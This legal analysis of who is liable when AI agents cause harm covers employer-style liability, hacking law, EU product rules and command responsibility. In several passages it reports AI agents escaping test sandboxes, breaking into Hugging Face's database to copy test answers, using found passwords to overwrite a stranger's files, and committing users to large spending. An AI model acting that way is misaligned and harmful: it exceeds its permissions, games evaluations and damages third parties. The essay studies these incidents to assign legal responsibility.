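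Sykes also found that the case for the rule is weaker where an employer cannot observe how carefully employees work. A company can record everything an AI agent does and correct every copy at once, which no employer can do with drivers. But the records do not always show why the agent acted as it did, and correcting one fault may leave a related one in place.

The law usually holds companies liable for what their employees do at work because companies control their employees, profit from their work and are best placed to correct them. Diamantis (2021) argues in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that the same reasons apply to the algorithms companies run.

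A gap in liability also affects whether companies hire people or use AI agents. Suppose a firm's human staff cost $10 million a year and cause $1 million of harm, for which the firm pays. AI agents could do the same work for $9.5 million but would cause $3 million of harm. Including harm, the total cost to society is $11 million with the staff and $12.5 million with the agents, so society is better off with the staff. But if the firm isn't liable for harm caused by AI agents, it would pay $11 million for the staff and only $9.5 million for the agents, so it replaces its staff. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, writes that some companies have already noticed this loophole and are automating quickly to reduce their liability. The security writer Bruce Schneier makes the same objection in *AI and Liability* (2026), asking why a firm would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI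 were cheaper and also let the firm avoid liability for mistakes.

### A tool cannot commit a tort

The main obstacle is still that no legal person has committed a wrong. DeMott explains that only a person can be a legal agent or principal, and that American agency law treats a program, like a typewriter or fax machine, as an instrument of whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, uses the phrase "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes such a program as a machine and its user's tool.

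English lawyers have reached the same conclusion. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English law applies to harm caused by AI. The statement does not bind courts, but they are likely to consult it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the Taskforce's reasoning that an employer can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. An AI tool is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the tool carelessly.

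The taskforce also identifies duties that a company cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. If an AI system causes harm that such a duty covers, the hospital or employer is likely to be liable even if it was reasonable to use the system. This comes close to vicarious liability but does not require a wrong by the software. However, these duties protect patients and employees, and a stranger whose database an AI agent breaks into would rarely have such a claim.

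Diamantis's 2021 article shows how the lack of an obvious wrongful act can make it harder for a victim's family to establish liability. In 2015 a robot at a car plant entered an area it was not supposed to enter and crushed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. If a colleague had carelessly driven a forklift into her, the wrongful act would have been obvious. Because a robot killed her, her husband, who sued five robotics companies, had to look for an earlier careless act by one of them that had led indirectly to her death. Years later none of the companies had settled.

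### What could replace the employee's wrong

Diamantis proposes that a company be liable for harm done by an "employed algorithm" as if a human employee had done it, in both criminal and civil cases. A company employs an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and draws substantial benefits from it. Courts could then apply their existing rules about employees without declaring software a person. The proposal may not cover a company that sells a program and can no longer alter it, because the company lacks control, or a volunteer who maintains free software, because the volunteer receives little benefit.

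A year later Diamantis was more doubtful about the available models of vicarious liability. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he sets criteria that any such model should meet, including good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption, and values that matter to programmers, such as explainability. He finds that most models fail, though he expects their failures to help identify a better one. The criteria could conflict. For example, a rule that the deployer always pays would be simple to adopt, but it could put the cost on a shop that cannot repair the model.

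*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) goes further and proposes recognising machines as a new legal category, legal agents without legal personality. The deployer would be liable for tortious harm that the machine causes in the course of its deployment, a phrase modelled on "the course of employment". Huberman defends the rule on grounds of fairness more than deterrence, arguing that without it a blameless victim bears the loss whenever nobody can trace the harm to a careless human.

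Huberman keeps the requirement that the harm be tortious, so a court would have to judge the machine's conduct as if a person had done it. A self-driving car, for example, might have far fewer accidents than human drivers but one day fail to see a white lorry against a bright sky. A careful human driver would have braked, so by that standard the car drove negligently and its deployer pays. If the standard were the best that such a car could do, the claimant might lose. The human standard gives the company a reason to fix rare and strange errors as well as to improve the car's average performance.

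Lior proposes a similar analogy in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021). She would treat the AI system as the legal agent and the person or company behind it as the principal, who would be strictly liable for harm the system causes under the rule that applies to employers.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, focus on the state of mind that many wrongs require. They propose ascribing intentions to AI programs, by presuming that the programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and holding the people behind the programs to objective standards of conduct. Depending on the task, the standard might be reasonable care, strict liability or the very high duty of a trustee. They argue that nobody should be able to lower the standard by replacing a person with AI.

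Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why the law considers a defendant's actual state of mind. An American politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, because a stricter rule would frighten people out of speaking. A language model has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened, so they see no reason to extend the protection to it. But when a model falsely says that someone committed a crime, they compare it to a badly designed product and would hold its designers liable only if they were negligent. A claimant would therefore still need expert evidence about safeguards, which vicarious liability might make unnecessary.

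In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay reply that lawyers make too much of AI's lack of a mind. Courts enforce a contract that one side signed as a joke if it looked serious to the other, and they convict corporations, which have no minds either. Gervais and Nay conclude that existing rules can attribute an AI system's conduct to people or companies without making it a legal person. When two programs agree on a sale, for example, the intention to contract comes from the deployers' decision to use them for trading. This reasoning works well for contracts because the deployer wanted contracts of that general kind. It is less convincing for a burglary that nobody wanted, where the decision to deploy shows at most that somebody accepted a risk.

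### Whether autonomy defeats control

If employers are liable because they control their employees, a company might say that it cannot control an AI system that chooses its own methods. Huberman raises this worry, drawing on Matthias's argument about learning machines, and then answers it. If the company were right, nobody would be liable for the most autonomous systems, which may be the most dangerous.

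Employers have never had as much control as this objection requires. A hospital is liable for its surgeons even though no manager could direct their every movement in an operation. Employers can choose whom to hire, what work to assign, how to supervise it and when to dismiss someone. Companies have similar powers over AI agents, since they decide what data and tools a system can access and can usually switch it off. A developer has much less control over a model it has published for anyone to download, and the comparison with an employer does not hold in that case.

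By contrast, the UK taskforce considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. This makes sense if the developer chose to build in the autonomy, since no user was there to prevent the harm.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to the whole analogy on other grounds. A legal agent agrees to act for a principal, but software cannot agree to anything. Agency law also relies on penalties, such as lost pay or a lawsuit, which do not deter software. Desai and Riedl would instead use the law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. For instance, a customer's AI agent deals with an online shop through an interface the shop designed, so it can buy only what the shop allows.

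These are good reasons not to copy the rules between employer and employee, but they matter less when an agent injures a stranger. The prison kitchen case shows that vicarious liability does not depend on an ordinary employment contract. This liability is meant to influence the employer, here a company that fears lawsuits and can retrain the model. The safeguard that Desai and Riedl describe works for commerce, where both sides cooperate, but OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's production database without being offered any access.

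### Intent and computer crime

A missing state of mind causes the most trouble in criminal law. Cohen and colleagues list the principal offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. These include intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information, and knowingly sending code and so intentionally causing damage. Anyone who suffers loss from a violation may also sue for damages.

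One offence covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby recklessly causes damage, where recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company might commit this offence by running a highly capable hacking model with the safeguards off and some route to the internet. But although recklessness is enough for the damage, the access must be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended any access to Hugging Face.

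They cite two precedents, neither of which quite closes this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. Morris had written the program to enter other people's computers. He argued that he had not intended any damage, but the court held that the statute then required intent only for the access. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge allowed a claim over unintended damage to a car from a remote software update, which Porsche had deliberately sent to its customers' cars. Both defendants meant to reach the kind of machine they damaged, whereas OpenAI meant its models to attack practice machines.

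A court could fill the gap by attributing the models' own apparent intent to the company, as Ayres and Balkin's presumption might allow. The evidence of intent would be strong, since a jury would readily call the same raid for the test solutions intentional if a human had carried it out. However, Ayres and Balkin developed their approach for defamation and copyright, not crimes, and criminal courts generally resolve real doubts about a statute in the defendant's favour. Congress would probably have to settle the question. Hugging Face would have the same problem in a civil claim under the Act, because it would have to prove a violation. The Act also rules out claims for negligent software design.

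An executive order of June 2026 gave prosecutors political encouragement by telling the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, though it cannot change what the statute requires. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and the name of whoever approved each decision to reduce safeguards. A company with such a record can more easily deny recklessness. Keeping the record may also improve safety, since people tend to think harder about a decision that bears their name. But a company could produce the paperwork without changing the test.

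### Treating the output as the company's own

Courts can treat what software produces as the company's own statement, which avoids the question of whether software commits wrongs. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death, relying on the airline's website chatbot, which wrongly promised a discount. Air Canada refused to honour it. The tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission", according to the Canadian law firm Lerners.

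The tribunal found the airline itself careless, so it did not have to decide whether the chatbot was. Thompson (2024) explains in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that Air Canada owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages. The case is famous but carries little weight as a precedent. The legal scholar Steve Hedley, who shared the case with colleagues in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it a low-level decision with only a rather superficial analysis of the problem. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the UK taskforce's view that the inquiry should focus on the company's careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, not on the false statement itself.

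A Munich court went further in a judgment against Google dated 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's reasons. The summaries used their own words and structure, and they made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources, one of which did not mention the publishers. The court concluded that the summaries were Google's own content, and that Google was responsible for them because it had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms.

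German courts hold a search engine that just lists other people's pages liable only after somebody has notified it of an obvious violation, as *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI summaries because people can use the internet well without them. The ruling also closed a responsibility gap. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims, so without a claim against Google they would have had no adequate remedy.

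The judgment is not final, and Google told reporters that it would appeal, according to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Vetrugno lists similar reasoning from courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter in the Hamm case. The ruling is also limited evidence about liability for damages. The publishers obtained an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law does not generally require fault for such an order, but it normally does for damages.

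California has dealt with the same problem by barring the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. It enacted the ban, AB 316, in October 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had tried that defence and calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The statute creates no new claim, so claimants still have to establish negligence or some other ground of liability. Foreseeability remains open to dispute, so a developer might make much the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do.

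All three approaches determine whether an AI agent's act counts as the company's own, but an injured stranger usually has to prove fault as well. Air Canada had published an inaccurate tool for its customers to rely on, so its fault was easy to show. When an AI agent escapes from a carefully built test and breaks into another system, treating the intrusion as the developer's own act does not prove that the developer was careless.

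### Dogs and tigers

Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center model their proposal on animal law, which has long held keepers liable without proof that anyone did wrong. English common law distinguished two kinds of animal. The keeper of a tiger, for example, was liable for the harm it did, however strong the cage, but the keeper of a dog was strictly liable only if they already knew that particular dog was dangerous. People loosely describe the dog rule as giving every dog one free bite.

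The distinction suits AI quite well. A customer service chatbot resembles the dog, while a model with reduced refusals that a company uses for hacking looks more like the tiger. The rule about knowledge would also reward developers for taking early incidents seriously. Copies of a model are more alike than two dogs, so one bad incident could put the developer on notice about every copy. But the rule would also reward developers for testing less, because they would then know less about the dangers. To prevent this, courts would have to count what the developer should have known.

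Huberman rejects the comparison with wild animals, arguing that keeping a tiger adds danger to ordinary life, whereas a self-driving car may well be safer than the human driver it replaces. His point is fair for cars but not for every AI agent, which gives courts a reason to judge the particular use instead of AI in general. Animal law also offers no guidance when an AI agent signs a contract or defames somebody, because animals do neither.

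### The July 2026 intrusions as an employee's work

Suppose OpenAI had hired a human penetration tester, someone who attacks computer systems to find their weaknesses, to break into practice machines. The tester then gets out of the practice network, breaks into Hugging Face and copies the answers to the test. OpenAI would very probably be vicariously liable, because it chose the worker and the task and wanted the results. The case differs from *Morrison* because the tester broke in to do well at the assigned job. An order to stay inside the practice network would not protect OpenAI from liability, just as a ban on speeding does not protect the delivery company.

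OpenAI's models easily meet Diamantis's two conditions. OpenAI trained them, wrote their instructions and ran the test, and it learned from the test what its models could do. If a court accepted the comparison with employees, Hugging Face would not have to prove the hardest part of its negligence claim, that OpenAI was careless to rely on its barrier. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses the incident alongside the UK taskforce's statement. Under that statement, the comparison fails because the models are not legal persons. An English court would instead apply negligence, under which a developer can be liable for its system's autonomous actions unless the harm was unforeseeable.

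| Approach | Would OpenAI pay even if its barrier was reasonable? | Main obstacle for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, without the autonomy defence | No | Proving that OpenAI took too little care |
| Models as employees | Yes, if a human tester would have committed a tort | Agency law treats software as a tool |
| Models as dangerous animals | Yes, if they count as tigers or OpenAI knew of the danger | Courts may regard AI as an ordinary activity |
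| Intrusion as OpenAI's own act | Only where the claim requires no fault | Most claims for damages do require it |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Yes, if the access counts as intentional | Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it |

Anthropic's case is more complicated because it told its models that they were in a simulation. A human tester who believed that would think the break-in was allowed. That belief would be a strong defence to the crime of intentional unauthorised access, but generally not to a civil claim for trespass. In the worst incident, the model recognised that the target was real, and a human tester who did the same would have lost the defence. Anthropic's victims need the employee comparison less than Hugging Face does, because they can point to Anthropic's own mistake about the internet connection.

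Treating AI agents as employees would affect safety spending most where a developer has already taken reasonable precautions, because negligence law gives it no reason to do more. If OpenAI were liable as the employer of its models, it would have to pay for their break-ins even when its barrier was adequate, so it would have a financial reason to ask whether the test needed a route to the outside at all.

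## Dividing liability among developers, deployers and users

In the Hugging Face case, the employee comparison pointed to a single employer, OpenAI. But most AI agents reach their users through several companies. Suppose a developer trains a general model and sells access to it. A software firm adapts the model into an AI agent that maintains servers, and a hosting company runs it for its customers. One customer, a shop, tells the agent to free up storage space. The agent finds a password in an old file and logs in to the server of a design studio unconnected to any of them. It copies the shop's files there and overwrites the studio's project archive.

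### Who is the employer?

Under Diamantis's test, a company employs an AI agent if it has substantial control over the agent and benefits substantially from it. Several companies employ this agent by that standard. The developer shaped the model's behaviour and can retrain it, the software firm wrote its standing instructions, and the hosting company decided which machines it could access. All three earn money from it. The shop also benefits, but it controlled only the task the agent was given.

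Under the borrowed-employee rule, which courts already apply, a firm that borrows a worker from another firm becomes liable as the employer if it takes over control of how the worker does the job. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), an English harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because the firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. The hire contract called the driver the firm's employee, but the judges did not treat that as decisive.

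By that reasoning the shop is not the employer, because it chose the task but not the method. Choosing between the developer and the software firm is harder, since both shaped how the AI agent works, but a court may not have to choose. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's assistant on loan to another firm crawled through a factory duct, broke a sprinkler and flooded the building. The Court of Appeal held both the lender and the borrower vicariously liable and made each bear half.

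The independent-contractor exception could leave no one liable for harm caused by an AI agent. A customer is usually not liable for an outside plumber's mistakes, and an AI agent that receives a goal and plans its own steps looks similar to the plumber. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that applying agency law naively would therefore reward companies for giving up control. The exception also rests on the assumption that the victim can sue the contractor instead, but nobody can sue an AI agent.

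The interaction-based framework in *Acting with AI* uses the exception more narrowly, to protect users. In one of its cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman had chosen the goal but not the means, so on this view liability should normally pass to whichever company built or deployed the agent without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. The shop would avoid liability for the same reason.

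### One payer for the whole loss

The studio may not know which company made the crucial mistake. Under joint and several liability, it can collect its whole loss from any company that is liable. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares from them, a right called recourse.

Suppose the loss is $3 million, and a court assigns 50% to the developer, 30% to the software firm and 20% to the hosting company. Under joint and several liability, the studio can demand all $3 million from the hosting company, which can then claim $1.5 million from the developer and $900,000 from the software firm. If the software firm is bankrupt, the solvent companies have to cover its $900,000. Many American states have limited joint and several liability so that some or all defendants owe only their own shares, in which case the studio would lose the $900,000.

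Joint and several liability gives the hosting company a reason to check its suppliers' finances and safety records before signing contracts with them. It also encourages plaintiffs to sue the richest company in the chain, even when that company's share of the blame is small.

### Why dividing the bill can weaken care

Economists usually recommend putting liability on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. In the running example, a developer that bears the whole $10 billion loss spends $50 million on care, because cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2% saves it $80 million in expected liability. If a court always splits the loss equally between developer and deployer, the developer saves only $40 million, which is less than the care costs. It therefore doesn't take the care, and the accident stays five times as likely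 as it should be, even though the two companies together still pay for all of the harm.

Making the developer bear all the liability works only if nobody else needs to take care. Suppose the deployer can remove another 0.1 percentage points of risk by restricting what the AI agent may access, which costs $4 million a year and prevents $10 million of expected harm. The developer's precautions are worth their cost to it only if it bears at least 62.5% of the loss, and the deployer's only if it bears at least 40%. Those shares total more than 100%, so no fixed split gives both companies enough reason to take care. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result for teams in 1982.

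Rules that depend on each company's conduct can do better, because a careless company may then have to pay the entire loss.

| Rule | Does the developer spend $50 million? | Does the deployer spend $4 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer always pays | Yes | No |
| Equal split | No | Yes |
| Developer 70%, deployer 30% | Yes | No |
| Negligence, with the right standard for each | Yes | Yes |
| Developer pays unless the deployer was careless | Yes | Yes |

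Under negligence, if the developer takes care, the deployer would face $20 million in expected damages for skipping its own precautions, so it spends the $4 million on them. But if both companies take care, the victims of any remaining accident get nothing. The rule in the last row compensates those victims and requires the court to set a standard of care only for the deployer.

Herbosch's position is close to that last row. People who never chose to deal with an AI system should have claims against both its developer and its deployer, but strict liability would be too rigid for the deployer. The more a deployer knew about the system's limits, the more care a court should expect from it. Developers would then have a reason to explain those limits, since a well-informed deployer would bear more of the loss. They might also overwhelm deployers with warnings, which courts could prevent by counting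 only information that a deployer could realistically use, such as a test result showing that the model tries passwords it finds.

Kolt would divide liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources for repairing it. Evidence of that ability includes access to safety tests and the power to change the AI agent's design or operation. The two criteria can point to different companies. For example, a software firm may have been best placed to stop the AI agent from using stray passwords, while only the developer can afford a large judgment. Joint and several liability can satisfy both criteria if the developer pays the victim and then recovers money from the software firm, but the developer will recover little if the firm has no money.

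*Acting with AI* would have a court examine the AI agent's log step by step. Overwriting the archive was a means to the shop's goal, but it was irreversible and harmed a third party, so the agent should have asked for confirmation first. If the agent had instead pursued a goal unrelated to the instruction, the paper would treat the episode as a frolic, for which the user would owe nothing and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. This approach separates the shop's liability from the companies' quite well, but it helps much less in dividing the loss among the companies, because the paper often assigns responsibility to "the developer or deployer" without choosing between them.

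### Contracts and indemnities

Companies can change these shares by contract. Under the equal split, the deployer also gains $40 million if the developer takes care, so it could offer $20 million towards the cost. The developer would then pay the remaining $30 million to save $40 million, and both would be better off. If bargaining always worked this well, it would hardly matter whom the law made liable first.

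Herbosch doubts that it does, because experiments have not confirmed the theory well and nobody can fully predict what an AI system will do. The number of deployers also matters. If 100 deployers share half the liability equally, each gains only $400,000 from the developer's care and would rather let the other 99 pay for it.

The usual contractual tool is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal liability. It does not bind the victim, who can still sue the developer and leave it to reclaim the money from the deployer. If a deployer with $10 billion has agreed to indemnify the developer in full, the developer expects to lose nothing and has no reason of its own to spend the $50 million on care. If the deployer has only $1 billion, the developer remains exposed to the other $9 billion, and taking care still saves it $72 million. An indemnity from a deployer that cannot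 cover the full loss therefore reduces safety less than one from a deployer that can, provided that the victim can sue the developer. If the law lets the victim sue only the deployer with $1 billion, the victim bears the remaining $9 billion of the loss.

Contracts can also shift losses to customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes them. A bank can impose such a term on its customers, but not on someone outside the contract, like the design studio.

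### Who is liable under the EU directive

European law now names the liable parties in some detail. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm caused by defective products, without proof of carelessness, and eases the claimant's burden of proof. The law's preamble, in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers and extends the rule to software that customers use through the cloud, so a European developer cannot avoid this liability by arguing that it sells a service.

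In the server case, the software firm is the manufacturer of the AI agent. The hosting company also counts as a manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own brand. The model is a component, and its developer is liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the software firm's design or from the firm's instructions to the developer. The shop only uses the agent, so it is not on the list of liable parties.

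A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, alters the existing one or increases the risk. Retraining a customer service model to administer servers could easily qualify. The modifier can defend itself by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change, but further training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to confine to one part.

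If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, against the company that stores and ships the product. A distributor is liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and national law governs recourse between them. No contract can limit what the injured person may claim, but companies can agree on recourse among themselves. The directive expressly lets a small software maker obtain a waiver of recourse from the manufacturer that builds its software into a product.

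The design studio would probably recover nothing under the directive. Only human beings can claim, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. A family could claim for photographs the AI agent destroyed, but businesses such as Hugging Face must rely on other law, mostly national rules on fault.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October over reviving such rules. National governments have also been slow to put the revised Product Liability Directive into their own law. Only Hungary had done so by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU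 Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer cannot see what users do with their copies, and it cannot correct those copies or switch them off.

The EU directive is more lenient toward manufacturers that have given up control of their products. A company that can still update its software remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A company that can no longer update its software can argue in its defence that the defect probably arose after release. But an open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, and a court might decide that this keeps the model within the developer's control.

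The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, that company is liable for the software's defects, not the original developers. The exemption suits a volunteer's code library, but it is less clear how it applies to a large company that gives its model away to attract customers for paid services. Courts will have to decide whether that is commercial activity. Some open-weight licences also restrict use, so models released under them may not count as free and open-source software.

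Kolt's worry about rewarding companies for giving up control is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer can't change a copy after publishing it. If the developer had no liability after publication, it would have little financial reason to spend $50 million on testing, even if no later user could reduce the risk as much for the same money. But making it pay for every later misuse would probably stop solvent companies from publishing weights, including those of models whose benefits outweigh their risks. A negligence rule focused on the decision to publish would be more reasonable. Liability would then depend on what the developer could have found out by testing, including how easily a user could remove the safeguards.

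### When lawsuits reach the supplier

Developers of general models may respond to liability by refusing to supply risky industries, much as suppliers of materials stopped selling to American makers of medical implants. In June 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt after its products had begun to fail. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each device.

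Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019) counts 651 lawsuits over the jaw implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. It had earned only a few thousand dollars from the material. DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, as did Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which had faced similar litigation over breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers. Many of the rest demanded indemnities, and proof that the buyer had the insurance and assets to honour them.

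Galasso and Luo compared patents in implant technologies with patents in other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the product failures themselves could have discouraged inventors. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but implant patenting then fell by 36% relative to the other devices. The decline was steeper among American firms than among foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. This makes lost access to materials a more likely cause than a general fear of implants. Polymer patenting did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the polymer market.

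In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects material suppliers that take no part in designing, testing or producing a medical implant, as long as the material is not dangerous or defective. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years. Galasso and Luo treat the recovery as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, since implant makers had also found new materials and offered their suppliers stronger indemnities.

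Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without fully counting the benefit of fewer failed implants. Two earlier large studies, one of them their own, had found that liability on average encourages innovation, partly because companies look for safer designs. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that medical device firms launched fewer new products in categories hit by lawsuits but did not slow their patenting.

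Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. The danger is greatest when a large company supplies many industries, its customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and the harm is too hard to predict for a contract to cover it fully. A model developer might stop serving medical start-ups, for example, if one start-up's bankruptcy could lead all its patients to sue the developer instead. Kolt sees a related risk in holding specialised AI agents to a higher standard of care, because rich developers might leave those products to smaller companies that make them less safely.

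The comparison with DuPont supports only a narrow immunity for model developers. DuPont's polymer was an ordinary material that Vitek turned into an implant, whereas a developer trains the behaviour that may cause the harm and, if it hosts the model, can monitor how customers use it. A law like the 1998 Act would protect a developer if a customer built its sound model into a badly designed medical device, but would not clearly protect one whose model used a stranger's password without permission, because the fault may lie in the model itself. DuPont won in court but still left the market, so a quick way to dismiss weak claims might keep suppliers in risky industries without excusing those that sell unsafe models.

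## Command responsibility when the subordinate is a machine

A company that expects lawsuits can buy insurance, raise its prices or, like DuPont, leave the market. Under command responsibility, people who could have stopped their subordinates' crimes but did not can go to prison, which nobody can insure against. Some lawyers want to apply it to commanders of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, when a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it.

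### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War, when Japanese troops killed many thousands of civilians, especially in Manila. American prosecutors did not prove that he had ordered the killings. His lawyers argued that the American advance had cut his communications, so he did not know of the crimes and could not have stopped them. A US military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control his troops, and in February 1946 the Supreme Court let the sentence stand. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops and that he was now being punished for losing it.

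Later rules partly answer Murphy's objection because they require real control and some degree of knowledge. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) identifies Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) as the first international text to set out the doctrine. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda then applied their own versions. Most of the debate about AI concerns Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

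### The elements of Article 28

A prosecutor must prove that the accused had effective control over subordinates who committed a crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in response. The ICC can try only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The intrusion into Hugging Face would therefore fall outside Article 28 of the Rome Statute even if a military commander had run OpenAI's test.

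In command responsibility, effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, whereas in the law of state responsibility it means direction of a specific operation. Rank is evidence of a commander's effective control but does not prove it. In the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, ICC judges listed ten signs of effective control, including the power to give orders that are obeyed, send troops into battle and withdraw them, discipline them, and control their weapons and money. Even strong influence is not enough. A preacher who inspires soldiers to burn a village is not their commander if he cannot order them to leave it.

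Article 28 has two standards of fault. For military commanders, it is enough that they "should have known" about the crimes. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) interprets this as a negligence standard. Civilian superiors, such as ministers or company heads, must have known or have "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, and the crimes must concern activities within their responsibility. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals used a standard between these two, under which the superior "had reason to know". The table applies all three to a unit that is shooting prisoners.

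| What the superior had | Military commander, ICC | Any superior, Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | Civilian superior, ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of the shootings, which the superior read | At fault | At fault | At fault |
| A report that lay unread on the superior's desk | At fault | At fault | At fault only if the superior deliberately ignored it |
| No report, because the superior never asked for one | At fault if a reasonable commander would have asked | Not at fault | Not at fault |

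Most people who build AI systems are civilians, and the civilian standard (bottom row) makes it safer for them not to investigate.

### How judges assessed Bemba's response

In 2002 Bemba sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup. They murdered, raped and looted. Bemba stayed mostly in Congo. When he heard the allegations, he set up an inquiry, put several soldiers on trial for looting and wrote to the UN's representative in the country. The trial judges thought these steps too limited, since he could have withdrawn the troops, for example. They convicted him in March 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

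The appeals judges acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two. They ruled that the trial judges had convicted him partly for acts outside the charges and had misjudged what he could reasonably have done from another country. A commander need not take every conceivable measure and may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of those available. Buchan and Tsagourias explain that flaws in a commander's measures count against him only if they were serious, he was aware of them, and he had the practical ability and the authority to correct them.

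This resembles the reasoning in the American case about the tugboat without a radio. It also shares a weakness of negligence law, since a commander who takes visible but ineffective measures has a fair chance of acquittal. Being far from the fighting helped Bemba, and it could also help commanders of autonomous weapons, which are used partly to keep people at a distance.

### Guilty of the crime or of neglect

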